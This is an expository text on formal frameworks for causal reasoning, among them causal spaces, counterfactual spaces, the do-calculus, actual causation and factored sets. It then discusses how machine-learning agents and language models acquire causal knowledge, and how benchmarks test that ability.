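A causal space can represent a correlation between two variables without including their common cause. Park and colleagues emphasize this point, using the example of ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise and fall together although neither affects the other. A causal graph with only those two variables and no arrow between them implies that they are uncorrelated, so one has to add temperature, then perhaps the state of the economy, and may still have missed other common causes. The advantage is smaller than this example suggests, because users of graphs often draw a two-headed arrow to represent common causes they can't name.

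Causal spaces handle cycles more easily than structural models do. In Park and colleagues' example of a rice market, a large harvest goes with a low price when nobody interferes. If the government holds supply at 3 million tonnes, the price settles around 4,500 won per kilo. If it fixes the price at 6,000 won, farmers grow more, and supply settles around 4 million tonnes. Supply and price therefore affect each other. Structural equations with such a loop may have no solution or several, so most authors exclude loops or consider only equations with exactly one solution. A causal space avoids this problem because it lists the distributions directly instead of deriving them from equations. It can even represent the thermostat from section 8, which no structural model with two variables could fit, because it allows any distribution for the undisturbed room.

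The axioms also handle continuous time. Brownian motion, for example, models something that wanders at random at every instant, such as a speck of dust in water. Suppose the speck starts at 0. Half a second later, its position has a standard deviation of 0.71, in suitable units. If we learn that the speck was back at 0 after one second, the standard deviation at the halfway point falls to 0.5, because a speck that had strayed far would probably not have returned. If somebody instead puts the speck back at 0 after one second, the standard deviation at the halfway point is still 0.71, because moving the speck doesn't change its past. A structural model can't express this, because it computes each variable from its direct causes. In continuous time there is always another moment between any two, so no earlier position is the direct cause of a later one.

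Because of this freedom, the axioms rule out less than a structural model does, as the coins show. In a structural model, the limit that Pearl used against Lindley puts the chance of heads on coin 2, after somebody sets coin 1 to heads, between 0.45 and 0.95. The two axioms of a causal space allow any number from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues count it as a merit that the observational distribution and the kernels are "completely decoupled". This is a merit if setting a variable involves more than giving it a value, as when an illness "sets" somebody's weight. But it is a serious drawback for a doctor with records of 850 patients, because the axioms let her conclude nothing from those records about what the treatment does.

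A causal space for the garden path has 781 free numbers, while the truncated product formula needs only 11. Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, study how to combine and relate such spaces, but reducing the number of free numbers requires assuming that something stays the same from one setting to the next. Graphs are a good way to write down such assumptions. Park and colleagues expect existing frameworks to be much more useful than causal spaces in most applications, and they compare their own work to the measure theory under ordinary statistics, which few practitioners work with directly.

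Causal spaces add a new primitive, meaning an object that is assumed instead of derived. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) contrasts them with structural models, which encode causes in equations, whereas a causal space starts from the kernels. These kernels consist of probabilities. For the coins, they amount to nine ordinary distributions, one for each combination of leaving each coin alone, setting it to heads or setting it to tails. If Dawid's regime indicator F is given nine values, each with positive probability, the whole causal space fits inside one of Kolmogorov's probability spaces. Causal spaces are therefore a layer on probability theory rather than a rival to it. They are evidence for the language claim, since the four lines of the table share one observational distribution, and slightly against the necessity claim.

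The framework of Park and colleagues draws a useful distinction. A variable has an active effect on an event if setting it changes the event's probability, and a dormant effect if setting it alone changes nothing but setting it together with other variables does. With the invented numbers from section 2, Hesslow's contraceptive pill has a dormant effect on clots, because it changes the risk only when an intervention also prevents pregnancy. If the model leaves out pregnancy, however, the pill has no effect by the same definitions. Whether the pill counts as a cause therefore depends on which variables the model includes, which is roughly the problem Suppes had.

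### Copies of the world

Each kernel describes one setting at a time, so a causal space cannot represent the probability that the man who died in the coin trial would have lived without treatment. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) takes two copies of the world, the actual one and an alternative, and assigns a probability to every pair of outcomes. The result is an ordinary probability space whose outcomes are pairs.

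In one of their examples, 90 per cent of patients with a disease survive. A patient survives in both the actual world and the counterfactual one with probability 0.89, dies in both with probability 0.09, survives only in the actual world with probability 0.01, and survives only in the counterfactual one with probability 0.01. A patient who died in the actual world therefore also dies in the other with probability 0.09/0.10, or 0.9, even though his treatment is the same in both. The worlds share his state of health but not every chance event in the illness. Pearl's three steps would give a probability of 1, because they keep all the background terms, which makes the two worlds identical unless someone changes an equation. In a counterfactual space, the modeller chooses how much the worlds share, from nothing to everything.

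In a second example, 17 of every 100 students skip a revision class and fail the exam. The table shows how those 17 would have done if they had attended.

| | Attend, pass | Attend, fail | Skip, pass | Skip, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Somebody makes them attend | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

If the 17 students choose again for themselves whether to attend, three pass, or 18 per cent. Of the five who choose to attend this time, one passes, or 20 per cent. If somebody makes all 17 attend, four pass, or 24 per cent. The 20 per cent is the probability that a student would have passed if we had seen her attend, rather than made her attend. Pearl's usual method doesn't cover this case.

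Only the bottom line needs causal kernels. They satisfy the two earlier axioms and a new one, under which setting something in one world never changes the probabilities of events in the other. That is why both lines add up to the same 17 students.

Pearl ranks questions about seeing, doing and imagining in that order, with each kind building on the one before. Park, Yang and Icard reject that ordering. On their view, counterfactuals and interventions are separate extensions of probability theory, and neither requires the other. Icard was also one of the four people who proved the causal hierarchy theorem, but the two positions are compatible because the theorem defines a counterfactual by means of altered equations. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "counterfactual". Pearl's counterfactuals suppose that something was set differently, while theirs also cover the supposition that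 it simply turned out differently. People do reason in the second way. "If the barometer had been high, the weather would have been better" is a sensible remark, though nobody thinks that pushing up the needle would improve the weather.

The paper's treatment of potential outcomes bears most directly on the necessity claim. It gives each treatment its own world, so Y(0) and Y(1) are outcomes in two different worlds. The construction that reproduces Rubin's framework is then an ordinary probability space with no kernels, because an intervention in one world becomes an observation in another. Balke and Pearl's twin networks used two copies of a graph to similar effect in 1994. Whether interventions need an addition to probability theory therefore depends on how many copies of the world the model contains.

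The axioms don't help anyone find the numbers. Nobody can check the 0.89, just as nobody can check the link between Y(0) and Y(1), so Dawid's objection applies to it too. Park, Yang and Icard grant that nobody can check a counterfactual against the world without assumptions, and that questions about the effects of actions often don't need counterfactuals. They still think exact rules are worthwhile because people reason counterfactually all the time. That is a fair defence of the axioms, but it doesn't give a court any reason to trust a specific figure such as 0.89.

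### Two causal rules and ordinary probability

*Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-Calculus* (Yin and Zhang, 2022) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes of any kind fit together, to examine how much of Pearl's do-calculus is about causes. It adds nothing to probability theory.

One can draw each variable in a causal graph as a box with an input wire for each direct cause and an output wire for the variable's value. One can plug outputs into inputs, split a wire so that one value feeds several boxes, and cut off unneeded wires. For the barometer, one can build a diagram that takes in the weather and puts out a needle position, but not one that takes in the needle position and puts out a forecast that depends on it, because connected diagrams run only from causes to effects. The boxes therefore have no counterpart to Bayes' rule, which one would use to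 infer the weather from the needle position.

The diagram doesn't specify what goes inside the boxes. It becomes a causal Bayesian network if each box contains a table of probabilities, or a set of deterministic structural equations if each contains a function. The boxes can also list which outputs are possible, without probabilities. Whatever follows from the wiring alone holds in all these models.

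Two rules follow from the wiring. In the notation of section 3, with A, B and Y as before:

Under the decomposition axiom, P(y, b | do(a)) = P(b | do(a)) P(y | do(a), do(b)) if A interrupts every route by which Y influences B or by which something else influences both Y and B.

**Screening-off.** P(y | do(a), do(b)) = P(y | do(a)), if A interrupts every route by which B influences Y.

Ordinary probability supplies the rest. It always allows the split

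P(y, b | do(a)) = P(b | do(a)) P(y | do(a), b)

and comparing this with decomposition gives P(y | do(a), do(b)) = P(y | do(a), b), provided that no probability is zero. That is Pearl's Rule 2 for the case where nobody has observed anything else. Screening-off is his Rule 3 for the same case, and where both conditions hold, the two together give Rule 1.

Pearl's rules also allow for further observed variables, which is where colliders and the awkward last clause of Rule 3 come in. Yin and Zhang show that this extra generality comes free. From their two rules and ordinary probability they derive the truncated product formula, and all three of Pearl's rules, in full, follow from that. The garden path illustrates the main step. Seeing the season, the rain, the sprinkler and the wet path tells us as much about slipperiness as setting all four would, by decomposition. Once somebody has set the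 wetness, the other three make no difference, by screening-off. And setting the wetness is as good as seeing it, by decomposition again. So

P(slippery | season, rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(slippery | wet)

This independence follows from two rules about intervention, and one could check it in records of a path on which nobody has intervened.

The result is a theorem that adds no new primitive, and each side of the dispute can use it. A follower of Pearl can correctly point out that the causal rules make sense in models without any probabilities, so they can't be just a restatement of probability theory. Dawid could correctly answer that in a probabilistic model both rules are equations between ordinary distributions under different regimes, which is what his statements about F express. The result also slightly supports the usefulness claim, since Yin and Zhang expect rules that ignore colliders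 to be easier to learn, though nobody seems to have tested this on students.

### Which event was the cause

Lawyers ask a narrower question, which of the things that happened caused the outcome. In a well-known example from Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people call Suzy's throw the cause, although the bottle would have broken without it. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Pearl had developed a definition for such cases that depends on structural equations. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate it for any model that settles what would have been true if something else had been. A caused B if:

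1. A and B both happened.
2. There is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false.
3. No weaker statement than A would do in its place.

For Suzy's throw, C is "Billy's rock does not hit the bottle", which is true because the bottle was already broken. If she had not thrown and C still held, the bottle would have survived. This does not work for Billy's throw, because "Suzy's rock does not hit the bottle" is false and so can't serve as C.

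The definition applies to the possible worlds of Lewis and Stalnaker, which have no equations. Halpern and Pass prove that it agrees with the older definition on structural models if C may only list the values of variables. If C could be any statement, every event would be a cause of every other. For example, let C be "A happened or B did not". C is true because A happened, and if A had not happened while C stayed true, B would not have happened either.

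In another case, the answer depends heavily on which alternative counts as nearest. Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by typing a 100-digit code. Under the older definition, his running away caused the explosion, because some code would have worked. Under the new one, with C restricted to lists of values, the answer depends on what he would have typed had he stayed, so he is responsible only if he knew the code. That seems right, but Halpern and Pass concede that the older answer seems better for a one-digit code.

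The new part is a definition based on counterfactuals, so someone still has to supply the facts about what would have happened. The definition shows that we can talk about causes without structural equations, but the sailor in section 2, who thinks that the needle controls the weather, would get answers that reflect his belief. The definition doesn't use probability, and Lewis' proof rules out reading its "if" as a conditional probability.

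### Factored sets

Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different primitive in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). He describes each possible outcome by a set of separate basic choices, called factors, much as coordinates describe a point. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. His main theorem, which he extends to conditional independence, is that two variables have histories with no factor in common exactly when they are independent in every distribution that treats the factors as independent. Suppose that coin 1 shows heads 80 per cent of the time and that coin 2 matches it 90 per cent of the time, whatever coin 1 shows. Whether the coins match is then independent of coin 1 but not of coin 2, since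 they match in 97 per cent of the throws where coin 2 shows heads and 69 per cent of the others. If that independence does not depend on the particular probabilities, coin 1 and the match have no factor in common. But coin 2 and the match together determine coin 1, so coin 1's history must lie within coin 2's, and coin 1 comes first. Testing only whether the coins are independent of each other cannot reveal this order, because the graph in which coin 1 causes coin 2 is Markov equivalent to the one in which coin 2 causes coin 1. The method fails for fair coins, where the match is independent of both, and showing that one variable comes before another does not show that setting the first would change the second. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to variables that are exact functions of others, such as the position of an object computed from the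 pixels of an image, which causal graphs handle badly.

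## How the dispute bears on machines that reason about causes

Axioms for causal reasoning, such as the do-calculus, do not supply the causal facts they are applied to. A machine that acts on its own must get those facts from its designers, its data or its own experiments. The theorems limit what it can get from data, and Pearl has drawn strong conclusions from them about artificial intelligence.

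### What Pearl claimed about learning machines

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl argued that machine learning worked almost entirely by fitting patterns in observed data, and that such systems "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection". For example, he said they could not answer what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. He repeated the argument in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), but exempted prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where actions matter less.

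One part of this, the data claim, is a theorem for any learner that makes no causal assumptions. Pearl points out that changing the training objective makes no difference, because whatever property of the observed data a system optimises, it still has only that data.

Suppose a neural network learns from the 850 patients' data to predict recovery from T and Z. To estimate the recovery rate if everyone were treated, a programmer can enter T = 1 for every patient and average the outputs, which gives about 0.64. That estimate is correct if Z is the patient's sex. If Z is blood pressure at the end of the study, the correct answer is 0.54, and the programmer should have left Z out. The network is the same in both cases, so whoever uses it has to supply the causal knowledge.

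Pearl also said that most learning machines of 2018 had only data of this kind, which could change. He concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", and in 2019 he expected causal modelling to become the dominant approach in the next generation of AI. That has not happened. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learn from text and from trial and error, and their designers don't build a causal graph into them.

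### One garden in several designs

Engineers have built causal reasoning into machines in several ways, which differ in what the machine stores. A short program based on the garden path illustrates the difference. In it, flip(p) is true with probability p.

```
dry       = flip(0.5)
sprinkler = flip(0.8 if dry else 0.2)
rain      = flip(0.1 if dry else 0.6)
wet       = sprinkler or rain
```

The sprinkler runs mostly in the dry season, when rain is rare. The question "Is the path wet when the sprinkler is off?" has three versions with different answers.

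| Question | Probability that the path is wet |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices that the sprinkler is off | 0.50 |
| Somebody turns the sprinkler off | 0.35 |
| The sprinkler was on and the path was wet. Would it have been wet with the sprinkler off? | 0.20 |

The chance of rain is 0.1 in the dry season and 0.6 in the wet season. If the sprinkler is seen to be off, the season is wet with probability 0.8, so the chance of rain is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. Turning the sprinkler off gives no information about the season, so the two seasons remain equally likely and the chance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. In the last version the sprinkler was running, so the season was dry with probability 0.8, and the chance that it had rained is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

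Probabilistic programming languages let people write a model as a program like this one and leave the calculation to the computer. Pyro, which Uber released in 2017, has one function for each of the first two questions. Its "condition" function keeps the sprinkler's line and weights the possible runs by how well they fit the observations. Its "do" function replaces the line with a fixed value, just as Strotz and Wold deleted an equation from a model.

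The replacement depends on how somebody wrote the program. One could draw the sprinkler first and then the season:

```
sprinkler = flip(0.5)
dry       = flip(0.8 if sprinkler else 0.2)
```

With the other two lines unchanged, this version produces every combination of season, sprinkler, rain and wet path exactly as often as the original. But replacing its first line with "off" gives 0.50, because this program sets the season based on the sprinkler. The two programs have the same joint distribution but give different results for the intervention, which illustrates the language claim.

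The first version also has a practical advantage. In an undated interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl recalls that the experts who helped build early diagnostic systems always drew arrows from causes to effects, though nobody asked them to. He came to think they did so because such relationships stay the same when other parts of the system change. If a carmaker moves one part of the engine, the mechanic changes one entry in his diagnostic system and keeps the rest. In the garden, suppose the climate changes and the dry season's share rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In the first program, only one number has to change. In the second, all three do, because the sprinkler's 0.5 becomes 0.68 and the two probabilities of a dry season become 0.94 and 0.50.

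John Winn of Microsoft Research showed in 2012 how to answer the same question without any operation on the program. He used gates, which are boxes drawn around part of a graphical model with a switch that turns the contents on or off. For the garden, the switch F chooses between two versions of the sprinkler's line:

```
sprinkler = flip(0.8 if dry else 0.2) if F == idle else F
```

To find the probability that the path is wet if someone turns the sprinkler off, the computer now conditions on F = off. This gives 0.35, while leaving F idle and observing that the sprinkler is off gives 0.50.

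F is the same device as Pearl's extra node of 1994 and Dawid's regime indicator. The gate also records that the season has no influence on the sprinkler once somebody has set it, which an ordinary arrow from F to the sprinkler does not show. Winn extended d-separation to graphs with gates, showed that the extended rule covers everything the do-calculus can do, and ran standard inference algorithms on such graphs. His design is strong evidence against the necessity claim because it is a working procedure, not just an argument that one could exist.

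The last question in the table needs more than either function in Pyro, because rerunning the altered program would draw a new season and new weather. In 2021 Zenna Tavares and colleagues published a programming language for counterfactuals that treats every variable as a function of the underlying random draws. An intervention changes the function and leaves the draws alone, so a programmer can follow Pearl's three steps by conditioning on the original program, intervening, and reading the answer from the altered program. A programmer could get the same 0.20 in an ordinary probabilistic language by adding a second path that has the same rain but its own sprinkler, set to off, as in a twin network.

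All these programs contain a number for every line, whereas Pearl's preferred design contains a graph without numbers. In the 2019 paper he describes an "inference engine" that takes in a graph, a question and data. It looks for a formula that answers the question, then estimates its value from the data and reports how well the data fit what the graph implies. If no formula exists, it stops and reports failure.

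Suppose the records include the sprinkler, the rain and the path, but not the season. The engine finds that adjusting for rain blocks the only back-door path, and the adjustment formula gives a probability of 0.35 that the path would be wet with the sprinkler off. If the rain is missing too, an unrecorded factor links the sprinkler to the path and the engine reports failure. The path was wet with the sprinkler off on 25 per cent of days. The sprinkler ran on another 50 per cent, and the records don't show whether the path would have been wet without it on those days, so the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

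In 2021 Kevin Xia, Bareinboim and colleagues used neural networks in this design. Each equation of a structural causal model becomes a small network that takes random noise as input, and a causal graph determines which networks are connected and which share noise. Such models can imitate any structural causal model with finitely many values, including ones with the wrong causes, so a good fit to the data guarantees nothing about interventions unless the graph constrains the models. Xia and colleagues therefore train two models on the same data, one to make the effect as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If both models give the same effect, the effect is identifiable and that is its value. The procedure resembles the test by Witty and colleagues.

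With unlimited records, the designs would answer the question about turning the sprinkler off as follows.

| Recorded variables | Graph with an identification algorithm | Pair of neural models | Program with priors on unknown numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler, rain, path | 0.35 | 0.35 from both | 0.35 |
| Sprinkler, path | Failure | 0.25 and 0.75 | Depends on the priors |

The top row is the same throughout. An engineer who wants a robot to stop and ask for help when it can't know the answer will prefer the first two designs. One who wants it to act on its best guess will prefer the last, and should check how much of the guess came from the data.

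### What an adaptable agent's choices reveal

The dispute over the do-calculus does not settle whether a machine needs a causal model to act well. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent of any design needs one to make good decisions after many different interventions on its environment without retraining. The proof shows that an observer could reconstruct the environment's causal graph and probabilities from the agent's decisions.

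An invented example shows the method. A path is wet 90 per cent of the time when it rains and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. An agent bets on "wet" or "dry" and wins a point if it is right. It is told beforehand about any interference, including the odds if a lottery decides what is done. In one lottery, somebody makes it rain with probability p and otherwise dries the path. The chance of a wet path is then 0.9p, so a perfect agent switches its bet from "dry" to "wet" when p passes 5/9. An observer who sees the switch can divide 0.5 by 5/9 to get 0.9, the chance of a wet path when it rains. In another lottery, somebody prevents rain with probability p and otherwise wets the path. The chance of a wet path is now 1 − 0.8p, so the agent switches from "wet" to "dry" at p = 0.625, and the observer can work out the 0.2. The observer has then learned from the bets alone that rain affects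 the path and by how much.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose expected loss, compared with the best possible decisions, stays below some limit. If the limit in the example is 0.02 points per bet, the agent can switch slightly early or late, and the observer's estimate of 0.9 can be off by about 0.02. Doubling the limit roughly doubles the error. The observer may also miss a weak causal link. Richens and Everitt ran the method on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables, and its errors grew with the agent's losses. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for decisions with small losses.

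The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with interventions on every relevant variable in its environment, including hidden ones, and with every mixture of those interventions. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so the proof covers an agent that bets on the weather but not a robot that moves objects. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such robots. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the theorem has exceptions for finely balanced environments.

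Here, an agent has "learned a causal model" if its decisions contain the same information as one. An agent that used a giant table listing the right bet for every lottery would qualify, even with no graph inside the machine. The result assumes that the agent already does well under interventions, so it is unsurprising that its decisions reflect the effects of those interventions. It is more surprising that one simple decision reveals so much, including how hidden variables affect one another.

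Pearl's supporters can fairly cite the theorem for the view that robust machines need causal knowledge. But it doesn't support the necessity claim, because its agent receives a description of the intervention as an extra input and responds to that, much as Dawid's decision maker conditions on F. The theorem also doesn't show that machines can always learn the causal knowledge they need. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can produce a robust agent of this kind.

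*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and other colleagues, considers agents that do act on their environment. The environment is fully observed, and what happens next depends only on its present state and the agent's action. The paper proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals, some with many steps, must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each result. The proof again works by offering choices. To find the chance that pushing a stiff door opens it, one can ask the agent to choose between two goals for 100 pushes, "open it at most k times" and "open it more than k times", and raise k until the choice changes. If the true chance is 0.3, a good agent will switch near k = 30.

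The estimate improves slowly as goals get longer. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the goal's length, so halving the error takes goals four times as long. The paper extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to somewhat less capable agents.

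When everything is observed, no hidden factor can influence both an action and its outcome, so a model that predicts what follows each action is already a model of the action's effects. The 2025 theorem is therefore less informative than the 2024 one about the cases that divide Pearl from his critics, where someone else chose the actions for unrecorded reasons.

### Text and records of action

Pearl revised his view of machine learning after ChatGPT appeared. He told his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), in the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* that he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training data that contain causal information. He had asked ChatGPT about a prisoner whom two riflemen shoot on a captain's signal. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if one rifleman had held his fire.

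Pearl told Mackenzie that the restrictions of his hierarchy "do not hold anymore" for systems that learn from text. He was more accurate later in The Peterman Post, where he said that language models don't violate the restrictions, since they learn from what doctors and other people have already concluded about causes. The theorem still holds, but these models don't meet one of its conditions.

Any reader who knows that drugs don't change people's sex can tell the direction of the arrow for the 850 patients from the sentence "Z is the patient's sex". Data on any number of further patients could not settle it. Books and articles also report the results of randomised trials, which are interventional probabilities stated in words.

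A language model learns an observational distribution over words. The data claim applies fully to that distribution, so one can't infer from the words alone what people would write if somebody changed the conditions under which they write. But the words may still carry information about drugs or rain. As with the hospital that asked patients which doctor they wanted, the level of a question depends on the list of variables.

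Causal information of this kind is only as reliable as the writers it comes from. If most writers on some subject shared the sailor's belief that the barometer controls the weather, a model that imitated them would tend to repeat the mistake, and more text of the same sort would not correct it.

Records of what agents did are a harder case. Every row in the table of 850 patients records somebody's action, but the table doesn't settle what the effect is. A machine that logs its own observations and actions can record whatever influenced its choices, since it has access to the inputs it acted on. It can't do this for the logs of a doctor who noticed how pale a patient looked and didn't write it down. Bareinboim and colleagues build their account of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, around this difference between learning from one's own trials and from somebody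 else's.

Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning stands at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn from many games that one move is better than another, but can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried, or about two actions together. This is correct if the program makes no assumptions. Two drugs that each help alone may be deadly together, and separate trials won't show it. But chess programs choose good moves in positions they have never seen, because their networks treat similar positions alike. More generally, Richens and Everitt point out that neural networks exploit many regularities besides causal ones, and that these may often be enough.

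In a LessWrong discussion of the interview, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, one commenter suggested that ChatGPT picks up both knowledge and decision-making by imitating people who ran their own trials. That seems right, but newer systems also run trials themselves. A coding agent that changes one line of a program and reruns the tests has intervened while holding everything else fixed, and it can repeat the experiment as often as needed.

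### Tests of language models

The early tests mostly measured causal knowledge from text. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, a Microsoft study from 2023, reported that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the best existing ones on a range of tasks. One task was to decide which of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. GPT-4 got 97 per cent right from the variables' names alone, whereas the older methods worked from measurements. The result is good evidence that text contains causal information, but the task did not test whether GPT-4 could find the direction of causation from data.

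The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from calculation with *CLadder*, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question gives a short story with a causal graph and some probabilities, and some stories use made-up words so that general knowledge doesn't help. GPT-4 answered about 62 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and about 70 per cent when a prompt led it through the steps of a causal calculation. Models have since improved so much that these scores are only of historical interest.

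Dettki, Lake and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared people with four language models on colliders, in which two causes share an effect, as when either rain or a sprinkler can wet a path. Each had to judge how likely one variable was, given some of the others. GPT-3.5's answers were often nonsensical, while the better models were often closer to the correct probabilities than people were. However, the questions were only about observations, and the causal structure was given, so they can all be answered by keeping only the cases that match the given facts.

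Pearl's own proposed test is stricter. He told The Peterman Post that a machine should get raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, and some experiments to run, but no articles in which people have already interpreted such data. He thought language models would fail. In January 2026, on the podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he still argued that they would not lead to human-level AI (Harris, 2026).

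*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) describes a small experiment of roughly this kind. Participants choose which objects to place on a "blicket detector", a device that responds to the right objects, and have to work out which ones matter. The device follows either a disjunctive rule, where any one of the right objects is enough, or a conjunctive rule, where several must be present together. The answer isn't in any text, so a model has to find it by intervening.

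Adults usually do badly at conjunctive rules when they can only watch. They did much better when they could run their own tests, though they still needed more tests than for disjunctive rules. Some of the best language models identified the rule almost as well as people and also had more trouble with conjunctive rules, but they often chose their tests less efficiently.

The choice of tests matters a great deal. Suppose two of four objects are blickets and the detector needs both. Testing each object alone never activates the detector, so all six possible pairs remain. Testing all the objects except one shows whether the omitted object is a blicket, and at most three such tests are needed to identify both.

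The models in this experiment had learned from text how people reason about experiments, so they don't meet Pearl's condition that the machine start from raw data. Few people would meet it either, since they have had years of schooling and, in Pearl's view, are born with a template for causal models. The experiment does show that some language models can work out a new causal rule by intervening, without being given a graph or a do-operator. It doesn't show how they represent the rule internally, or whether they could handle the hidden influences that make real medical data difficult.
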